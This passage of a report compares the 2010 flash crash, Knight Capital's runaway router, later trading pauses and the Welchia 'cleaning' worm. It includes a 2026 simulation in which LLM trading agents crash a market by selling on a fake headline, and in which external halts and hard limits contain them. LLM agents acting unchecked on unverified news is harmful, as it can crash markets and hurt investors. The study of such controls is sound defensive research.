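Even before the crash, Market Makers tended to buy in the seconds when the price was falling, which dampens the fall, while High Frequency Traders tended to sell. High Frequency Traders were also very good at trading just before the price moved. Before a price rise on the three ordinary days, they accounted for 58 percent of the buying that used up the last 100 contracts on offer at the old price, compared with 34 percent of all buying that took up existing offers. Once the price had moved, their share fell to 15 percent.

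Neither group could have absorbed the sale of 75,000 contracts. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction, the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, and together they stayed below 6,000 on all four days. Fast traders who keep their holdings that small can buy a large seller's contracts and hold them for a minute or two, but then they have to sell too. Kirilenko and colleagues' 2011 version gives this as the reason the High Frequency Traders worsened the crash without triggering it. The published version describes the same trades but draws no conclusion about cause from the equation.

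The trade data exclude cancelled orders, and a stable average across 16 accounts could hide a change in one of them. Still, the study is good evidence for Caton's point about the crash, that programs can keep working as designed while the system they form collapses. Testing any one High Frequency Trader's program the day before the crash would not have revealed a fault.

High-frequency traders were less consistent in the stock market. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms did 40 to 50 percent of share trading by value, about as much as on other days. Between 2:30 and 2:45 they became net sellers, roughly in line with everyone else, and after 2:45 they traded considerably less.

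### The dispute over the cause

In May 2010, the regulators' staffs had no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, Compliance Week reported. Their final report, released on 30 September according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, placed the large sale at the start of the chain of events, in a market already short of buyers. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) nonetheless concluded that there was "no one culprit".

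The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected the next day that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume. The seller had accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. It had also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Berman responded to such criticism two weeks later, saying the staffs had known from the start that the program's sales did not line up with each move in the price. In their account, the program did its damage by changing how others traded, an effect that took several minutes to spread.

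The sale is better compared with the trades of investors who meant to keep their positions than with total volume, which counts a contract again each time it changes hands. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, investors who were net sellers for the day sold 33,944 more contracts during the fall than net buyers bought. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 in the same minutes. Without it, the two sides would have been almost in balance if everyone else had traded the same way. Many of them would have traded differently, since they were reacting to the falling price, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the sale played no part in the fall.

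Nanex, a market data company, also defended the program. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it argued that the seller was an unlikely cause of the plunge because it only posted offers for others to accept and never sent an order that could trade at once. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), who had the seller's own trading data, found in *The flash crash* that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

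Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the arbitrageurs. While arbitrageurs are active, a large seller in Chicago in effect reaches buyers in every connected market. If they stop, the seller reaches only local buyers, who may be few (Menkveld 2017). According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on the study, prices on different venues diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence suggestive. Their explanation fits the staffs' account quite well, because the same order lowers prices more when the seller has lost most of the usual buyers.

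Market conditions may have been worsening for hours. A 2011 study by Easley, Lopez and O'Hara, which Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity" long before 2:32. Order-flow toxicity is an estimate of the risk that market makers are trading with people who know more than they do, and a high level gives them a reason to withdraw. Their withdrawal would help to explain why half of the buy-side depth had gone before the large sale began.

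British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, on 21 April 2015 at the request of the United States. The charges included spoofing, which is creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC said in its complaint that Sarao's activity on 6 May 2010 had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, which established that he had spoofed but left open whether this contributed to the crash. The case is relevant to war because spoofing is the kind of bait that Scharre warned about.

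Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's spoof orders influenced the market. They rebuilt the E-mini's order book to the millisecond, ten price levels deep on each side. In the hour before the crash, sell orders accumulated in the pattern expected from Sarao's spoofing, but only at prices well away from the market. On the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book were almost unrelated to the next price movement. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the staffs' explanation consistent with the data. They could not exclude the possibility that some program monitored those deep levels and reacted to the sell orders, because nobody outside the trading firms has seen the programs' code.

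In the same data, reports of some SPY trades reached the public record later and later from about the start of the crash, so old, higher prices appeared among the new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. The confusing data could have driven traders out of the market until the marking brought them back, though Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and tenuous. Berman's interviews are evidence against it, at least for shares, because most of the firms that supplied liquidity took their prices directly from the exchanges rather than the public record.

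The staffs' account has held up best. Of the rival explanations, only Nanex's might exclude the large sale as a factor, and it conflicts with the seller's own records. Analysts have had data on every E-mini trade but still haven't settled how much each of the other conditions contributed.

### How the market recovered

CME Group credits the five-second pause with the recovery, and the price did reach its low in the same second that the pause began. But this was a single event, with nothing to compare it to. Aldrich and colleagues doubted that the pause alone was enough, and thought it might at most have been a necessary step towards clearing up the late data. Buyers might also have come without a pause once prices were low enough.

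The selling program kept running after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier pace. The program was still following the same rule, but the price rose throughout this faster selling because there were now buyers. In the 23 minutes after the pause, long-term sellers sold over 110,000 contracts net, and long-term buyers bought about as many.

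Those buyers had a reason to come back, because an E-mini is a claim on the value of 500 companies and nothing had happened to the companies. Anyone who believed that could profit by buying at 1,056, and could profit more if the price fell further. The pause gave such people, or more likely their programs, five seconds to place orders without the price moving.

The pause also worked without anyone having to recognise the danger, because CME Group had fixed the threshold in advance. A person could have switched off one selling program in thirteen minutes, but the steep part of the fall lasted three and a half, and professionals watching it told the SEC that they had not understood what was happening. CME could enforce the pause because every E-mini trade passes through its platform, whereas the New York Stock Exchange could slow only its own share of the trading.

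Two other safeguards did not take effect. CME Group capped a single E-mini order at 2,000 contracts, but Waddell & Reed's program sold in small pieces, so the cap did not limit its total sales. The rules for halting the whole stock market required a fall of 10 percent, and the Dow fell only about 9 percent before it began to recover. Regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual stocks.

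The E-mini traded on a single venue, which also made it easier to find out what had happened. The CFTC assembled its full order book within a few weeks. Share trading was spread over many exchanges, each with its own formats, so a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the data. Even then, the staff worked mostly minute by minute, because people who knew the systems had warned that nobody could reconstruct the market to the millisecond.

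The exchanges could undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 percent away from the market price, and the venues where Accenture had traded at a penny cancelled those trades too. A person who sold Procter & Gamble at a loss of 36 percent got no relief, because the loss was below the 60 percent threshold. CME Group cancelled no E-mini trades, so whoever sold at 1,056 in the last second before the pause bore the loss.

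## Later market breaks and how well trading pauses worked

After the 2010 crash, American regulators added safeguards for single shares, the whole market and individual brokers. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pause came only after somebody had traded at the bad price, and one mistaken trade could trigger it. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which was approved on 31 May 2012 and blocks trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. Under this rule, Accenture could not have fallen to one cent within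 three minutes, and orders could not have moved to another exchange during the pause.

At the same time, the SEC lowered the threshold for market-wide halts, which the 2010 crash had not triggered. The new rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 percent, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. These halts were first triggered in March 2020, on four days early in the pandemic. Investors were reacting to real news on those days, so we can learn little from these cases about how the halts would handle a runaway interaction between programs.

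In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls that block an order before it leaves if it looks erroneous or would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. A broker's limit can stop one firm's program before it moves any price, whereas a price band can react only after trading has moved a price.

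### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the causes, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would now send orders endlessly if it ran.

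In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

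The Knight malfunction involved one program reacting in one direction, so there was no feedback loop whose gain could be measured. But it meets another condition for a precedent, because people were watching, wanted to stop it and were too slow. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. From about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

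Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which worsened the problem by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a failing system.

An automatic limit would have stopped Knight's orders much faster. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that pace a working limit would have tripped within the first second. Price bands would have been less useful, because the SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 5 percent in only 75 of the 154 stocks.

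Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router failed. A few months later, another Knight desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and the firm fixed only that system.

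### Pauses that took away a price

Limit Up-Limit Down had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a worldwide sell-off. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 pauses to 327 such funds, but Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate, cited by SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar, that the funds accounted for about 85 percent, or nearly 1,100. That estimate fits better with the SEC chair's statement that many of the paused securities were funds.

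A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because arbitrageurs trade one against the other. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares, which slows the fund's fall. That morning, safeguards against a sudden collapse delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Arbitrageurs could not see what those shares were worth or sell them. Fund prices fell rapidly, some far below the value of the underlying shares, and the falls triggered pauses in trading of the funds.

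The safeguards had therefore removed some of the damping, but this was not the only problem. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply, although its shares are listed on Nasdaq and did not depend on the New York opening. The SEC staff's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse, and National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) mentions the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. Pausing one share on every venue can still leave related securities trading.

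Something similar may have happened to the pound. Early on 7 October 2016, during Asian trading hours, sterling fell about 9 percent against the dollar and quickly recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, coordinated an investigation. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (BIS, 2017) found several causes and gave considerable weight to the time of day and to "mechanistic amplifiers". A BIS press release, *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), cites heavy selling to hedge options and the execution of stop-loss orders. A dealer hedging certain options must sell more sterling as sterling falls, so hedging can deepen a fall, as stop-loss orders can.

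During the fall, the exchange automatically paused trading in sterling futures. The pause did not apply to the spot market, where people exchange currencies at today's price and where most currency trading takes place. According to the BIS report, as quoted in The Independent, the futures halt and the exhaustion of orders on the main spot platform "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity" by firms that relied on data from those venues. When futures trading stops, a dealer who uses futures to judge a fair price has to guess, and the safe response is to quote worse prices or none.

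The pause's contribution to the crash is uncertain. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), published on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, gives the same explanation but also notes that some institutions had staff with lower risk limits on duty at that hour. It says it is difficult to know how much weight each explanation deserves. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, a later analysis by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, concluded that investment banks and other dealers had amplified the crash by leaving the market. This supports the claim that dealers withdrew, but does not establish that the futures pause caused them to.

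A later technical failure showed how much currency dealers rely on futures. FX Markets' *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB* reports a Swiss National Bank study of a data-centre fault that shut CME Group's currency venues for about 11 hours. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by up to eight times in the worst-affected currency pairs. Those pairs had active CME futures and traded mainly on a spot platform that CME owns, so the eightfold figure doesn't isolate the effect of losing futures prices. Still, the outage makes the account of October 2016 more plausible.

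### Forced selling in crypto markets

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common trading pause. Many of their customers hold positions several times larger than their deposits, and an exchange's program liquidates (closes) a position once losses have used up most of the deposit. For a position ten times the deposit, that happens after a fall of somewhat less than 10 percent. The forced sale lowers the price and brings other positions closer to their own limits. If a 1 percent fall forces enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5 percent, the loop gain is 0.5 and the total fall is about 2 percent. If many positions have limits close together, the gain can jump above one when the price reaches them.

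On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, such liquidations spread across exchanges. The data company CoinGlass estimated the total at about $19 billion in a day, a figure that depends on what the exchanges publish. Some exchanges could not sell the failing positions fast enough, so they also closed profitable positions on the other side. This protected the exchanges but could hurt traders who had bought on one exchange and sold on another to cancel the risk, because closing one half left them exposed on the other. No authority could halt all the exchanges at once, and a pause on one would have left prices falling on the rest.

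The crypto liquidations resemble flash escalation more than Knight's malfunction did, because each forced sale could cause the next. But the liquidation rules exist to protect lenders from unpaid losses, so an exchange that switched them off would take on that risk. It would face something like the prisoner's dilemma in Velez-Green's scenario.

### Language models in a simulated crash

Traders have begun to let language models make decisions, and these models react to news as well as prices. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 published designs for such agents using a set of criteria called FARSIGHT. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena then measured the possible effects of those gaps.

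First they showed 108 market situations to each of three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each situation the model held 300 shares and was asked three times for an order to buy, sell or hold. The situations varied the stock, the price change over the last five minutes, whether the position had lost 3 percent, and whether an unsourced headline reported an SEC investigation into the company. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, nearly always the whole position. Without it, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent and the position was losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

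Next, they put up to 800 agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent decided once every four minutes, the delay Wang and Saxena had measured in a popular design. Other simulated traders, who knew the true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below it. Each share traded moved the price more when the market was volatile, as in 2010.

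Steadily selling *F* shares a second therefore holds the price about *F*/80 dollars below $100. To imitate 2010, a program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second, which lowers the price by 9.2 percent without any agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3 percent because their selling lowered the price and the lower price led them to sell more. With 400 Luna agents, which ignored price changes, the fall stayed at 9.2 percent.

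The fake headline crashed the market, meaning a fall of at least 5 percent, in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they followed. If the headline reaches 14 in every 15 agents and each sells 300 shares within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second, enough for a fall of 5.8 percent. The average fall in the runs was deeper, at about 9.6 percent, probably because each agent sold its whole position in one order. Luna's agents caused this crash too, so many programs could crash the market by reacting to the same headline at nearly the same time, without reacting to one another.

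Wang and Saxena also modelled Limit Up-Limit Down, which started no pauses in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. A sell-off spread over several minutes can stay inside the price band because the band is based on the average price over the last five minutes, which also falls. For example, if the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, just below the price.

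They compared this pause with controls outside the language model. An automatic halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped agents from trading once they had lost 3 percent. Another control let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

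| Brake or control | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

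The halt and limits together prevented the headline crash and stopped the agents from deepening either price shock. But when Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds, much as liquidations do in crypto markets. The 2010-sized crash also deepened, to 35.9 percent, when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four.

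The automatic halt sometimes trips when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms and still kept falls close to the level without agents.

The results held up in most of the variations Wang and Saxena tried. Letting Luna make live decisions in the ten minutes after the headline gave the same crash rates as using its measured behavior. The biggest difference came from giving each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes. The headline then crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, though still in 97 percent with 600. These rates are lower than in the earlier result, where every run crashed, and real agents are unlikely to share a clock.

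The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the depth of the market. The simulated share trades thinly. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents for the headline to cause a crash every time. That is about 1 percent of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

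The simulated buyers also knew the share's true value and never left the market, whereas in 2010 many buyers left because they did not trust the prices they saw. The simulation could therefore understate how far a real price would fall. It may also overstate how well a halt works, because stopping DeepSeek's agents removes sellers from a falling market, but many of the firms that stopped in 2010 had been supplying liquidity. Wang and Saxena's results support stopping programs that sell into a fall, but they do not test a halt that also stops the buyers.

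The Bank of England has raised the same worry about agents that behave alike. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The next month the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

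On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Breeden added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was running experimental simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

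Breeden suggested that this work could explore whether markets need new guardrails, similar to trading pauses or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also thought that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. A market-wide switch would still need a trigger, and Wang and Saxena's headline runs suggest that a trigger based on a five-minute average could miss a four-minute sell-off.

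## Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster

Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, removed Blaster and repaired the flaw that had let it in, but on several networks it did more damage than Blaster had. An exchange can halt every program that trades on it, whereas a worm spreads across networks with thousands of separate owners, each of whom has to stop it alone.

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced and patched a flaw in the part of Windows that lets programs on one computer request services from another over a network. An overlong request could overwrite the receiving computer's memory and make it run an attacker's instructions. A working attack program was public ten days after the announcement. Blaster, which reused code from that program, appeared on 11 August. Welchia, also called Nachi, followed on 18 August.

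For the first few hours, the number of machines infected with Blaster doubled about every nine minutes. Sensors watching 1/256 of all internet addresses counted roughly 106,000 infected machines in a day. But the hourly count began to fall within eight hours, as owners patched their computers or disconnected them. It then halved about every 12 hours for around four days, so most of Blaster's decline was over before Welchia existed.

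### How Welchia worked

Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, took the worm apart and described its cycle, which runs roughly as follows.

1. An infected computer checks that it is online by looking up Microsoft's internet address. If that fails, it tries again ten minutes later.
2. It sends pings, short messages that ask for a reply, to one address after another. One sweep covers the 65,536 addresses of the computer's own network. Others cover neighbouring networks, a network from a built-in list, or addresses chosen at random.
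3. It attacks each machine that replies, using either Blaster's flaw or another one in Microsoft's web server software.
4. If the attack succeeds, the new machine fetches a copy of Welchia and runs it.
5. The copy stops Blaster, if it is there, and deletes its file.
6. It downloads Microsoft's patch, installs it and restarts the computer.
7. It starts its own sweeps, unless the computer's clock has reached 2004, in which case it removes itself.

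Welchia's repair was incomplete. It removed only the original Blaster, although two variants were already circulating. It left the web server flaw unpatched and opened two new ways into each machine to pass on copies of itself. It could patch only certain language versions of Windows. Griffith lists Japanese among them, but the download links Griffith extracted from the program cover only English, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Nobody had checked that the patch would work with the other software on these computers, and a restart could interrupt something important.

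Blaster survived Welchia. Over two months from August 2004, the same sensors recorded more than 200,000 addresses still sending Blaster's probes. Most came from parts of the internet where the sensors had not detected Blaster during the original outbreak, so Blaster was still infecting new machines a year later.

It is unclear whether Welchia's author meant well, though the motive made no difference to the traffic. *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) notes that attackers routinely repair the machines they capture to keep rivals out, and it interprets Welchia's patching that way. It adds that Blaster made computers unstable, which would have been a nuisance to anyone else using them. But the program contained the message "2004 will remove myself", and an attacker who wanted to keep the machines would have had little reason to give them up after four and a half months.

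### What the pings did to networks

Each machine that Welchia cleaned became a new source of pings. A computer sweeping its own network would send 65,536 pings of 92 bytes each, only about 6 megabytes. But a thousand infected computers on the same network would send over 65 million pings per sweep, and the network's routers have to handle each one separately. According to Cisco's *How to mitigate the effects of the Nachi worm*, the high volume of pings overloaded the processors in its equipment, which then dropped other traffic.

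Network traffic also grew as Welchia cleaned more computers, and it was heaviest when almost none were left to clean. A computer that the worm had already repaired still answered pings, and it sent its own to addresses that other computers had just scanned.

Blaster also copied itself, but it strained networks much less than Welchia did. Weaver and Ellis attribute the difference to how each worm searched for machines to infect. Blaster searched at a low rate by trying to open ordinary connections, which slow down when a network is congested. Welchia sent pings at a high rate whether or not the network could carry them.

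On the worm's first full day, SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* reported a remarkable rise in pings, which use the ICMP protocol. Pearson (2003), in *Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP*, told university security staff that several universities had reported serious disruption. Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University, replied that evening that a storm of pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" there, on top of the effects of a power cut.

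Some universities temporarily blocked all pings inside their networks and at the border. This was a fairly good way to slow Welchia. The worm attacked only machines that answered a ping, so a block also hid new targets from it, and each university could impose one without anyone else's agreement. The drawback was that pings could not be used for ordinary work, such as finding faults.

Welchia also disrupted the US Navy's network, which Blaster had never infected. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*, the Navy had updated its antivirus software to recognise Blaster but was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. It planned to install the patch the week Welchia arrived. The antivirus company Symantec had no update for Welchia until Monday night, when the worm had already infected thousands of computers. Web services for 50,000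 computers nearly stopped. The Navy kept the network running and had contained the worm by Wednesday morning. An officer responsible for the network said he wished they had installed the patch two days earlier.

Welchia disrupted the State Department twice. In August it slowed the offices that issue passports. On 23 September the department could not use the system that checks visa applicants against lists of suspected terrorists and others, and American embassies could not issue any visas without that check. A spokesperson told internetnews.com that Welchia had slowed the network to a crawl but had not damaged the system itself (*Welchia Hits State Department Computers*).

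Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. The Associated Press, quoted by internetnews.com, put it at a few hours, while Eugene Kaspersky, then head of antivirus research at Kaspersky Lab, gave nine hours in ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus For Shutdown*. Neither explained what they counted as the outage. The department had cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned the network, so some of the outage may have come from the response rather than the worm.

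### Why this was not a spiral

Blaster had no rule for responding to Welchia. A machine running Blaster kept probing in the same way until Welchia or the machine's owner stopped it. Welchia did not need Blaster to spread. In Griffith's analysis, Welchia looked for Blaster only after entering a machine, and the Navy had thousands of computers infected with Welchia and none with Blaster. Without Blaster, Welchia would still have spread through the same flaw and sent the same pings. This evidence contradicts Kaspersky's claim that Welchia entered only machines that Blaster had already infected, which led Kaspersky to doubt that the State Department had ever had Welchia.

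This makes Welchia a one-way reaction. Its copies multiplied, much as a disturbance grows when loop gain is above one, but the growth came from one program copying itself and didn't require an opponent. The growth was also bound to stop when Welchia ran out of machines with either flaw. The harm came from the number of copies and how fast each sent pings.

The timing is closer to flash escalation. The Navy's staff were watching and wanted to stop the worm, but they were too late for thousands of machines. However, they had had the patch for a month and had delayed preparing for an attack, for reasons that were sensible at the time. Once the attack began, they contained it in about two days.

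A real exchange between worms began in early 2004, when the people who wrote Netsky and Bagle, two worms that spread by email, started reacting to each other. Versions of Netsky removed Bagle, and new versions of both carried insults aimed at the other worm's author. This was a closed loop, but it included people, so each round took as long as someone needed to read the rival's latest version and write a new one.

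### The race a cleaning worm has to win

A cleaning worm released sooner might have protected machines before Blaster reached them. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004), in *WORM vs. WORM*, proposed turning a malicious worm into an "anti-worm" that removes the original. Reusing the attacker's code would save time and direct the anti-worm to the same vulnerable machines. They tested the idea in simulations of Blaster, Code Red and Slammer, with several ways of spreading, and examined the effects on both the malicious worm and the whole network.

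Weaver and Ellis later simulated a malicious worm and a cleaning worm competing for 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine probing 200 addresses a second. At that rate, the malicious worm doubled about every 50 seconds and had infected 30 machines after four minutes. A cleaning worm released at that point and spreading at the same speed saved less than 3 percent of the machines in the median run. When both worms started together, the cleaning worm would save half the machines on average.

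The reason is that two worms of equal speed grow by the same factor, so a lead of 30 to 1 stays at 30 to 1 until there are no machines left to take. More generally, suppose that the malicious worm holds *I* machines when one copy of the cleaner is released, and that the cleaner probes *k* times as fast. If neither can take a machine from the other, then by the time the malicious worm holds *A* machines, the cleaner holds

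*B* = (*A* / *I*)ᵏ

The race ends when *A* and *B* add up to 300,000. The table shows the malicious worm's final share of the machines, ignoring luck in the first few infections.

| Cleaner released after | Machines infected by then | Same speed | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 4 minutes | 30 | 97% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 7 minutes | 300 | 99.7% | 42% | 7% |
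| 10 minutes | 3,000 | nearly 100% | 97% | 52% |

Doubling the cleaner's speed helps a lot after four minutes but hardly at all after ten. Weaver and Ellis also argue that an attacker can use any trick that speeds up a cleaner, so a defender can't count on having the faster worm.

A faster cleaner generates more traffic. If the cleaner is twice as fast as the malicious worm and starts after four minutes, it ends up on about 284,000 machines, each probing 400 addresses a second. Together they send about 114 million probes a second, nearly double what the malicious worm would have sent if it had taken every machine unopposed. This traffic continues until the cleaner stops probing.

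A cleaner does better if it can also take over infected machines, as Welchia could. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, describe this case with an equation for the number of machines the malicious worm holds. Leaving out repairs by people, it is

d*A*/d*t* = β₁ *S A* − β₂ *B A*

Here *S* is the number of vulnerable machines that neither worm has reached, and β₁ and β₂ measure how quickly the malicious worm and the cleaner find machines. The first term counts new infections, and the second counts infected machines that the cleaner takes over. If the two worms spread at equal speeds, the number of machines infected by the malicious worm starts to fall once the cleaner is on more than *S* machines.

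In the simulations, the malicious worm still infected 35 percent of machines at some point when both worms started together at the same speed. A cleaner that probed twice as fast cut this to 2 percent. The simulated networks had only 1,000 vulnerable machines and no unused addresses in most runs, so everything happened within seconds. The cleaner had to start within half a second of the malicious worm to keep infections below half of the machines.

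Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy also assumed that the cleaner would carry the patch itself, because thousands of machines downloading it from one server would overwhelm the server. Welchia instead downloaded the patch from Microsoft, and they say this caused severe congestion there. To account for the added patch, they varied the cleaner's size. On the slowest links, tripling it made each infection last about 50% longer, because the larger copies queued for longer.

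No matter how fast it was, a cleaner would not reach some infected machines, because an attacker who closes the hole after entering also shuts out any cleaner that relies on it. According to Weaver and Ellis, Blaster did this by accident on Windows 2000, because its attack left the faulty service unable to accept a second attack.

If a cleaning worm has to start within minutes, nobody has time to decide whether to release it. According to Weaver and Ellis, the best worm detectors of the time raised just over one false alarm a day. A defence that automatically released a worm at each alarm would therefore have attacked its own side's computers, and other people's, about once a day when there was no worm to remove. They also warn that even a government's cleaning worm could cross a border, and that if it did enough damage, the other country might treat it as an act of war. The release could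 then start an exchange of attacks between the two countries.

Welchia came a week after the Blaster outbreak, so its speed added very little protection, and it brought down networks. Machines still needed the patch because Blaster was still probing for them, but a worm that probed slowly could have delivered it with far less disruption.

*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests that cleaning worms might suit networks with a single owner, such as a company or government agency. It compares defences by the machines they protect, the bandwidth they use and the peak rate of probing. Weaver and Ellis reply that an owner who can install software on its computers in advance does not need a worm, because it can send patches to all of them directly, without searching for targets or risking an escape.

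### Removing PlugX by court order

Governments have since cleaned other people's computers without a worm. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX, a program for controlling computers and stealing information, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department said the Chinese government had paid a group called Mustang Panda to develop this version, and that most owners did not know their computers had it.

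In September 2023, Sekoia, a French security company, found the server that controlled the infected computers, and French police had taken control of the system by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. PlugX already had a self-removal command, which made it delete the files it had created, stop running and erase its own code. Like the FBI's earlier command to the Coreflood botnet, the command worked only on machines already infected.

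The FBI tested the command before using it on American computers. The tests had to show that the command worked, did not affect the computers' legitimate functions and did not collect their contents. In August 2024 the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. It spent months identifying infected computers in the United States, according to The Record, and then notified their owners through their internet providers.

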